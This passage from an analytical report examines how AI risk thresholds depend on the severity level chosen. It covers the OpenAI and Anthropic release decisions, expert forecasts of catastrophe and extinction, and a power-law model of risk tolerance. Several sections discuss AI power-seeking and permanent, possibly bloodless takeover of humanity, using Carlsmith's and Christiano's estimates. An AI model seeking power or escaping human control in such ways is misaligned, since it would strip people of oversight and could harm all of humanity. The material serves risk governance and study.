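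The rule to halt development was weaker in practice than it sounds. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In August it only suspected that the model was Critical, so the rule arguably did not apply yet. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. It can argue that it followed the rule, but a company that decides when to confirm a rating can avoid ever halting by waiting until its safeguards are ready.

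There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not simply give in. The delays to its largest training runs were costly, and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face incident and would have happened without the threshold. Astra's Critical rating is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could have cited Irregular's failure to find a successful attack on a fully hardened target and rated Astra High, like its predecessor. A Critical rating may impress some customers, but it also brings stricter duties and closer scrutiny.

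The evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI ignored its own line. Commercial pressure may still have affected how quickly the company judged its safeguards sufficient. Outsiders can't easily check this, because "sufficiently minimize" isn't defined by a number and the leaders who made the decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

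Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organizations used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing, which included major launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity*.

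On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because of a capability, and did not cite a number of deaths or an amount of damage. It is unclear what severity level, if any, the company applied. Its general definition of catastrophic risk covers existential threats and destabilized global systems, and would be hard to meet for a model whose most obvious danger was a wave of break-ins.

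Anthropic waited about two months between the restricted and general releases, while OpenAI offered the public a limited version of Astra almost immediately. Both companies ended up giving the public a powerful model with safeguards and giving selected organizations more of its hacking ability. Their policies set very different severity levels, so the decisions probably depended more on whether the companies could separate defenders from attackers than on how large a catastrophe each policy was meant to prevent.

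## How do estimates of AI risk change with the severity asked about?

Estimates of AI risk fall as the harm gets worse, but some fall far more steeply than others. Experts in one study judged a harm that kills at least a million people to be only two to four times less likely than one that kills at least a hundred. Experts in another gave a disaster that kills fifty people about thirty times the probability of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The difference in steepness comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from how researchers word their questions.

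### A scale with five levels

A Delphi study polls experts in repeated rounds and shows them each other's anonymous answers so they can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm 24 AI risks would do over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks in their own fields.

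For every risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
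| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech told the experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. OpenAI's definition of severe harm spans two levels of this scale, because thousands of deaths are level 4 and losses of hundreds of billions of dollars are level 5.

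Under "business as usual", meaning no new safety measures, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The figure was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralization of power, 16.6% for races between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safety measures, their figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, but every risk stayed above 5%. The risks overlap, so these percentages can't be added.

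Neil Thompson, the study's senior author, reported estimates for severe as well as catastrophic outcomes in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, his slides for the US standards agency NIST. For each of the top three risks, the experts put the chance of a severe or worse outcome at 30% to 50% and the chance of a catastrophic one at 7% to 22%. These ranges appear to span both scenarios. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, a catastrophic outcome is about two to four times less likely than one that is at least severe, although the minimum death toll is 10,000 times higher, at a million rather than 100.

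This drop is surprisingly small. One expert thought AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine, which would mean that some harm at the severe level has already happened. The catastrophic level is also easier to reach than its death toll suggests. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, but they were probably thinking of a breakdown of public trust or a huge financial loss, since hardly anyone would think it that likely to kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm grouped at one level may not be equally severe, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

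The catastrophic level includes everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so the study can't show how likely the experts consider extinction. Researchers have to ask about extinction separately.

### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that covered two very different severity levels.

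The milder harm was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The more severe harm was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimate for this as 2% by 2050, 1/31 of their estimate for the milder event.

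The casualty figure for the milder event is close to California's, but the damage figure is a hundred times higher and equals the financial minimum for the highest level of the Delphi scale. Even so, the two groups of experts gave very different estimates. The institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the milder event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% estimate for the event gives a probability of roughly 16% by that date. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities alone, and by an earlier date.

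Forecasters on the institute's panel disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to alarm governments into taking protective measures first. If they are right, those measures would make the largest disaster less likely, which would help explain the steep drop in estimates. For the business-as-usual scenario, the Delphi experts had to assume that nobody would add such measures.

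### From a tenth of humanity to extinction

The institute's best-known study of both mass death and extinction is from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes in a summary written with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts from June to October and tried to change each other's minds. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the forecasts for nuclear weapons as a comparison:

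| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe divided by extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 15 |

Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the approximate chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. For AI, this chance is 18% among the superforecasters and 25% among the experts, compared with only about 2% and 7% for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. A nuclear war ends when the missiles run out, whereas an AI that had killed a tenth of humanity might still exist and might still have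 a reason to continue.

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and its experts gave 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues say their own estimates differ from these partly because the tournament defined a catastrophe more strictly, as about 800 million deaths rather than one million.

### From damage to takeover, and from takeover to death

Some estimates use endpoints other than death tolls. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the path to an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened:

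1. Developers can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. Building such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
5. They go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity: 40%.
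6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the first four steps gives a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar damage. The fifth step, in which humanity loses its power, lowers the result to 5.4%, since people would stop the AI after the trillion-dollar damage in three cases out of five. The sixth lowers it only to 5.1%, because Carlsmith thought the loss of power would almost certainly be as bad as the term "existential catastrophe" implies. It therefore hardly matters which of the last two endpoints a threshold uses. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

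For Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI with human feedback, the endpoint matters much more. In *My views on "doom"*, a post from April 2023, he gave several probabilities:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover
- 20% for most humans dying, from any cause, within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within that time

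On these figures, about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. Christiano's estimate of "the risk from AI" could therefore be accurately reported as 11% or 46%, depending on the outcome meant. A threshold for mass death would leave out more than half of the futures he considered irreversibly worse.

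Christiano has since sounded more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, Forbes Australia quoted him as telling a Toronto audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Neither statement includes a numerical probability. His 2023 estimate of 22% had no fixed date, so he may now think a takeover is more likely, or may mainly expect it sooner. He also didn't say how many people would die, so his earlier figure of half the cases may no longer apply.

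In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. Some researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second version covers only some of the ways AI could lead to that outcome, so its median should have been lower, but it was twice as high. The words "inability to control" may have brought a vivid scenario to mind. If a small change in wording can double an estimate, a twofold difference between two severity levels is weak evidence that people distinguish between them.

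Americans seem to distinguish only slightly between loss of control and extinction. A YouGov poll of 1,770 adults from October 2025, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), found that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities, so they could stay the same even if everyone thought extinction half as likely as loss of control.

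### What the gaps imply for a risk threshold

Suppose a government tolerates a 1% chance of harm from AI by 2100, whether the harm is the death of a tenth of humanity or extinction. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of the first at 2.13% and the second at 0.38%, so if the government uses their figures, its choice of severity level determines whether AI exceeds the limit. The experts' figures are above 1% for both harms, so AI exceeds the limit whichever level the government chooses.

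The choice of forecaster can matter even more than the choice of severity level, especially for the worst harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12%. But when they considered a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, their estimates were 40% and 30%. The longer period must explain part of this convergence, but experts and superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel were also only eight percentage points apart on the milder event. A government that chose a low severity level could set its threshold without first deciding which forecasters to believe.

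The 2026 survey also connects severity to capability. The institute asked its panel to imagine two versions of 2030, one in which AI is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the first scenario and 5% in the second. If a government tolerated a 2% chance, its capability limit would fall somewhere between the two. That range is very wide, but few other forecasts narrow the limit even that much.

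Most developers need a narrower estimate, because their thresholds concern the risk that one model adds. In principle, they could start from a harm they can estimate and use the ratios to estimate the risk of more severe ones. If a model raised the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 0.1 percentage points, the tournament experts' ratio of one in four would mean that it raised the chance of extinction by 0.025 points. But the ratio depends heavily on how the harm is caused, as the nuclear figures show. For the chemistry tutor in the earlier example, the ratio would be practically zero. A developer would need a separate ratio for each pathway, and nobody has published a reliable set.

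Saeri and colleagues conclude from their results that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite American guidelines for dams. The comparison is weakened because dam regulators are mainly concerned with deaths, whereas a catastrophe on the Delphi scale could be purely financial, but it probably still holds. Even if only a fifth of that 10% were outcomes that killed a million people, the average toll would be 4,000 deaths a year, which no dam regulator would accept.

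### How reliable are the estimates?

Several of these estimates come from very few people. Carlsmith and Christiano each gave only their own opinion, and Christiano warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise because they changed from day to day. In the Delphi study, only 34 experts considered themselves qualified to rate environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safety measures in place. People who specialize in a risk may also worry about it more than others, and some participants had nominated themselves.

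The studies also summarize answers differently. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the group with a median of 5% had a mean of 16%. Medians from the Delphi study might have been much closer to the institute's figures. A single summary number also doesn't show how unsure people are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

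When people repeat an estimate, they can easily lose track of the outcome and time period it covers. The institute's September 2026 article says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction. According to Axios, Amodei's 2025 estimate was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this accurately but then describes it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

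Shendruk's main objection is that such figures have no data behind them and only sound scientific. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when a question is too complicated. They are right that Hubinger's 10% isn't a measurement. But a developer that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to release its model, and that decision implies some view of the risk. An estimate that specifies the harm and the date at least lets others see what they disagree with.

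AI models may soon improve on human forecasts. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, three times the human experts' figure. Their individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute found in July that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its standard test. However, questions about unprecedented catastrophes are very unlike those on the test, and Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to less traditional questions.

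Forecasts of AI progress give some indirect evidence of how reliable the forecasters are. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't show that AI will use those abilities to kill people.

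People will be able to test forecasts of the milder event directly, perhaps within a few years, because nearly everyone would survive a disaster with fifty deaths. Nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. Human survival until 2100 would hardly settle the argument either, because both groups thought it likely. The skeptics gave it a 99.88% chance and the concerned group about 80%.

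## Does a higher severity level always permit more capable AI?

A higher severity level never lowers the capability limit if severity is a death toll and the decision-maker tolerates the same probability of harm at every toll. Few decision-makers would do that. A government that accepts a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident with fifty deaths will want a much lower chance of one with five thousand. If the probability it tolerates falls faster than the actual probability as the death toll rises, the higher severity level gives the lower capability limit.

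### With a fixed tolerance

Any event that kills a million people also kills a thousand, so an AI system's chance of causing at least a million deaths can't be higher than its chance of causing at least a thousand. Suppose a government tolerates a yearly chance of 0.1%, whatever the death toll. A system with a 0.08% chance of killing at least a thousand people passes at that level, and it also passes at a million because its chance of killing that many is at most 0.08%. A system with a 0.3% chance of killing at least a thousand people and a 0.02% chance of killing at least a million fails at the lower level but passes at the higher one. Raising the severity level can therefore let more systems pass, but it can't block one that already passed.

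This argument doesn't depend on data about disasters, but it holds only if each severity level is a minimum with no upper limit. If a scale instead had one level for 1,000 to a million deaths and another for anything above that, an AI that could cause only disasters that kill more than a million people might pass at the lower level and fail at the higher one.

The argument also doesn't show how much looser the limit becomes. If every AI disaster that killed a thousand people went on to kill a million, both severity levels would give the same limit.

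### With a tolerance that falls

The chemistry tutor in the earlier example was permitted under the threshold for extinction, even though the decision-maker tolerated only a one-in-a-million chance of it. Raising the severity to extinction lowered the tutor's risk by more than it lowered the tolerance. A short formula shows when risk falls more than tolerance and when it falls less.

Let A be the yearly chance that an AI system causes an event with at least N0 deaths, where N0 is some low death toll. A rises with the system's capability if the safeguards stay the same. Let T be the highest chance of such an event that the decision-maker will tolerate. For a higher death toll N, assume that both figures fall at a steady rate:

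- The chance of at least N deaths is A × (N/N0)^(−a).
- The tolerated chance of at least N deaths is T × (N/N0)^(−b).

The exponents a and b measure how steeply the risk and the tolerance fall as the number of deaths rises. If an exponent is 1, ten times as many deaths means a tenth of the probability. If it is 2, the probability falls to a hundredth, and if it is 0, the probability stays the same.

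The decision-maker permits the system if its risk is no higher than the tolerated chance. Rearranging that condition gives the limit on A:

A ≤ T × (N/N0)^(a − b)

A higher severity level loosens the limit if a is greater than b, because the right-hand side then grows with N. It tightens the limit if b is greater than a, and makes no difference if they are equal. With a fixed tolerance, b is 0, which is the simple case.

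Suppose the two severity levels are 50 and 5,000 deaths, and the tolerance at 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year. If a is 1.4, which is about the figure for terrorist attacks, the risk of 5,000 deaths is about 630 times lower than the risk of 50.

| | 50 deaths | 5,000 deaths, b = 0 | 5,000 deaths, b = 1 | 5,000 deaths, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated yearly chance | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
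| Highest permitted A | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 790 | About 1 in 79,000 |
| Change in the limit on A | None | 630 times looser | 6.3 times looser | 16 times stricter |

A system with an A of 1 in 20,000 passes easily if the severity level is 50 deaths, but it is too dangerous if the level is 5,000 deaths and b is 2. Its chance of killing at least 5,000 people is about 1 in 13 million, and the decision-maker then tolerates only 1 in 50 million.

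The limit on A is a limit on risk, so a limit that is 6.3 times looser doesn't permit AI that is 6.3 times as capable. If A rises tenfold with each generation of AI, loosening the limit by a factor of 6.3 allows about 0.8 more generations, and tightening it by a factor of 16 allows about 1.2 fewer. If A only doubles with each generation, the same changes allow about 2.7 more generations and about 4 fewer.

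### How fast should tolerance fall?

British and Dutch regulators of chemical plants have had to choose a value of b, at least implicitly. The tolerance in the worked example comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site next to a housing estate.

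The figure began as a political judgement about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

A single point doesn't determine b. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, assumed that the point lies on a line with a slope of −1 on an FN-curve. An FN-curve shows how often events kill N or more people, with both axes on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −1 means that b is 1.

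The Dutch line is steeper. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the criterion for hazardous installations as a yearly chance of 0.001 divided by N², so b is 2. For 50 deaths, the Dutch criterion is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British one. For 5,000 deaths, it is 1 in 25 billion, which is 50,000 times stricter.

The Dutch figures are a reference line, not an absolute limit. Authorities may accept a plant whose risk is above the line, but they must justify accepting any plant, even one below it.

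TU Delft calls an exponent of 1 "risk neutral", because it gives equal weight to the probability and the number of deaths. An exponent of 2 is "risk averse", meaning that one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues defend this aversion, arguing that a vast number of small accidents can pass almost unnoticed, while a single large one can shock a nation.

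Shock alone is a weak reason to value lives lost in large disasters more than lives lost in small ones. HSE told its inspectors that researchers had recently questioned this kind of built-in aversion, and told them to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. The case for a steep line is stronger if the largest disasters do a kind of damage that small ones don't, especially if society could not recover from them.

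Neither line was designed for anything like AI. As Jonkman and colleagues explain, Dutch officials developed theirs for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to all major hazard sites, although reducing the risk costs far more at some sites than at others. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extended to eight billion deaths, the British line would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion, and the Dutch line about 1 in 6 × 10^22. Nobody could show that any powerful technology met either figure. The two lines show which values of b regulators have found reasonable for accidents with tens to thousands of deaths, but the right value for extinction could be different.

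A regulator who copied the Dutch constant of 0.001 would also copy an assumption about the number of sites. TU Delft derives the constant by dividing a national limit on deaths among about 1,000 independent installations. With only ten installations, the same method would allow each a constant of 0.1. A country might have only ten leading AI systems, but they would hardly be independent if they shared training methods or safeguards. The number of systems and their independence affect T, which moves the limit by the same factor at every severity level, so they can't change whether a higher severity level loosens or tightens the limit.

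Almost no AI developers state a numerical risk tolerance, so outsiders have little to calculate b from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that one company state the maximum risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. One such pair would show the company's tolerance at only one death toll, so outsiders would need a second pair to calculate b. For example, a company that tolerated a 1-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 5,000 deaths would have a b of 1.

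### How fast does risk fall?

There is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate a. The nearest evidence comes from terrorism, war and disease, where researchers often find that the sizes of the largest events roughly follow a power law, as the formula assumes.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide since 1968. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated an exponent of 2.38, which describes how often attacks of a given size occur. The formula uses the exponent for attacks of at least a given size, which is one lower, so a is 1.38.

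Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found almost the same value, 1.4, using 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They also examined whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, was an outlier. After removing it from the data, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack of that size during the period. An attack far larger than any other can therefore fit the pattern set by the smaller ones.

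Other kinds of disaster have lower values of a, so their largest events are less rare relative to smaller ones. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives an exponent of 1.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so a is 0.53. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found that deaths from epidemics vary so widely that the average appears infinite, although they stress that the real risk is finite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) reports that their estimate of a is below 1.

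The next table applies the formula to these values to show how the limit on A changes when the severity level rises a hundredfold, for example from 50 deaths to 5,000.

| Type of event | a | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 630 times looser | 6.3 times looser | 16 times stricter |
| International terrorist attacks | 0.93 | 72 times looser | 1.4 times stricter | 140 times stricter |
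| Wars between states | 0.53 | 11 times looser | 8.7 times stricter | 870 times stricter |
| Chemical and biological attacks (deaths and injuries) | 0.5 | 10 times looser | 10 times stricter | 1,000 times stricter |
| Epidemics | Below 1 | Less than 100 times looser | Stricter | More than 100 times stricter |

The higher severity level loosens the limit in every row if the tolerance is fixed, but tightens it in every row with the Dutch exponent. With the British exponent, the direction depends on the type of disaster.

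Whether a is above or below 1 makes a large difference to the average death toll. If a is 1.4, events that kill at least 50 people have an average toll of 175. If a is 0.5, the average is about 1.3 million, even with the toll of each event capped at eight billion. Nearly all the expected deaths then come from events so rare that a regulator may never see one. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that, for disasters of this kind, the frequent small events carry little information about the risk.

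Which row best describes AI depends on how AI would do harm. Guns and explosives account for 87% of the attacks that Clauset and colleagues sorted by weapon. An AI that mainly made such attacks more common would probably leave a near 1.4. An AI that helped people create contagious pathogens would bring a closer to the figure for epidemics. Expert forecasts in the 2026 survey, for fifty deaths and for a tenth of humanity, imply an even lower a of about 0.2.

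Some of these values rest on weak evidence. The figure for chemical and biological attacks comes from only 19 events, and Clauset and colleagues describe the casualty count for the largest, the Tokyo sarin attack, as erroneously high. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) disputes the result for epidemics, arguing that a truncated log-normal distribution fits the same data at least as well as a power law. A log-normal curve declines more steeply as the toll rises, so *a* has no single value.

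Clauset and Woodard could not rule out a log-normal curve for terrorism either. The log-normal curve gave an attack on the scale of 11 September a third of the probability that the power law did. The two curves would differ far more at a million deaths, which is far beyond any attack in the data. If a rises above 2 at such tolls, a higher severity level would loosen the limit even with the Dutch exponent.

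### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a stays fixed while A rises with capability. But a more capable AI may also make the largest disasters more likely relative to small ones, which would lower a.

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of causing at least 50 deaths, and a is 1.4. Its successor's chance is 1 in 10,000, and because it can also help with weapons that spread, its a is only 0.7. Both pass the British criterion at 50 deaths. At 5,000 deaths, with b equal to 1, the tolerated chance is 1 in 500,000. The older system passes, with a chance of about 1 in 13 million, but its successor fails, with a chance of about 1 in 250,000. A developer who measured only the risk of 50 deaths would see it double and miss the fiftyfold rise in the risk of 5,000.

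Even this can't change the result for a fixed tolerance, because the successor is still less likely to kill 5,000 people than to kill 50.

The formula also cannot apply beyond about eight billion deaths, because no event can kill more than the world's population. The risk curve may bend well before that point, as it does for Dutch floods. Jonkman and colleagues estimated the risk for areas enclosed by flood defences and compared each area's curve with a line with the Dutch slope. In most areas, the curve came closest to the line at a toll between 100 and 10,000 deaths. Raising the severity level would tighten the limit up to that toll and loosen it beyond.

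An AI that had killed seven billion people might be almost certain to kill the rest, so a could be close to zero at the highest death tolls. If the tolerance kept falling over that range, raising the severity level from seven billion deaths to extinction would tighten the limit on AI capability.

A scale based on deaths leaves out some of the worst outcomes, because a takeover that disempowers humanity may kill nobody. Suppose an AI has a 0.1% yearly chance of killing at least 50 people and a separate 0.3% chance of taking permanent control without bloodshed, and the government tolerates a 0.2% chance of either harm. The AI's risk is within the limit for 50 deaths but above the limit for loss of control. Most people would call permanent loss of control the more severe harm, so here a higher severity level gives a lower capability limit even though the tolerance is fixed. The nesting argument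 fails here because a bloodless takeover isn't also an event with at least 50 deaths.

A government could restore the nesting by comparing "at least 50 deaths or permanent loss of control" with "at least 5,000 deaths or permanent loss of control". But the AI in this example would then fail whichever death toll the government chose, because its 0.3% chance of a takeover counts in both tests.

Another option is to convert a takeover into an equivalent number of deaths. HSE, which faced a similar problem with industrial hazards, noted that comparing different harms may require weights that nobody agrees on. Its examples include "the fear of affecting future generations in an irreversible way".

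### The Oxford risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, avoids relying on a single severity level. Drawing on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, it recommends that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, place the result in a matrix, and assign the AI system to a tier such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". Each tier has its own safeguards, chosen in advance. If no safeguards can bring the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system.

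In their illustration, society might accept a minor harm at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and a serious harm at 1% but not 5%. The tolerated probability of serious harm is therefore 17 to 95 times lower. If "serious" meant a hundred times as much harm, b would be between about 0.6 and 1, below the Dutch exponent and no higher than the British one. The percentages are only examples, and Caputo and colleagues don't quantify either harm. Still, anyone who fills in such a matrix with real numbers chooses a value of b, perhaps without noticing.

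They also want safety buffers, margins that keep an underestimated risk from being placed in too low a tier. The buffers should be larger in higher tiers, which makes the effective tolerance fall faster as severity rises. Suppose a regulator uses the British exponent but halves the tolerance at 50 deaths and divides it by 20 at 5,000, which raises the effective b from 1 to 1.5. If a is 1.4, raising the severity level from 50 to 5,000 deaths would loosen the limit by a factor of 6.3 without the buffers, but would tighten it by a factor of about 1.6 with them.

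Caputo and colleagues think numerical tiers suit cybersecurity best. Organizations already report many attacks, and AI will probably cause minor damage to weak systems before it can do major damage to strong ones, so analysts can correct their estimates along the way. Numerical tiers suit loss of control less well, because the possible outcomes vary so much that severity is hard to estimate. They think damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment is inherently qualitative.

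Where severity can't be quantified, they recommend describing a set of representative scenarios. The highest tier would correspond to a scenario that had fully occurred, and lower tiers to one that had partly occurred. If that is also impossible, developers should use capability thresholds. This order is sensible for most harms but suits a takeover badly, because partial signs may be ambiguous, and by the time the full scenario has occurred, it may be too late to apply the safeguards for the highest tier.

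### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows A or a for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that historical data are sparse or absent, particularly for unlikely but very severe harms. They also warn that numerical scores can make uncertain estimates look precise. Koessler and colleagues add that a company facing a numerical limit has an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. All these problems are worst at high severity levels, where a small error in a has the largest effect.

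Researchers have begun to answer the objection by estimating the risk in steps. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts choose representative scenarios, divide each into a sequence of events, and estimate how likely each event would be without AI. They then use tests of AI systems to estimate how much AI changes those likelihoods, and combine the results. Researchers have applied the method to nine types of cyber risk. For loss of control, analysts would have no past cases to check any of the steps against.

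Regulators in other industries have worked with poor estimates for decades. Jonkman and colleagues report that risk estimates for Dutch industrial sites could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the analyst's judgement and the model used. The government responded by requiring everyone to use the same model. This made the estimates comparable, though not necessarily accurate, and made it harder to account for the differences between sites. An AI regulator could do the same, which would make it harder for developers to choose a method because it favours them.

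A regulator also doesn't need to estimate A to work out whether a higher severity level loosens or tightens the limit, because that depends only on a and b. If the power law holds, the size of the change is fairly robust too. Clauset and Woodard give a margin of error of 0.1 for their exponent, which would put the 6.3-fold loosening in the worked example between 4-fold and 10-fold.

The regulator does need A to say which particular AI system reaches the limit. If estimates of A could be wrong by a factor of 100, that uncertainty would matter more than the choice between 50 and 5,000 deaths in the worked example, unless the tolerance were fixed. Better evidence could narrow the range for A and a. A government would set b by deciding how much worse a large disaster is than a small one, and it could publish that value before anyone had estimated A or a.

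## How does the possibility of recovery move the limit?

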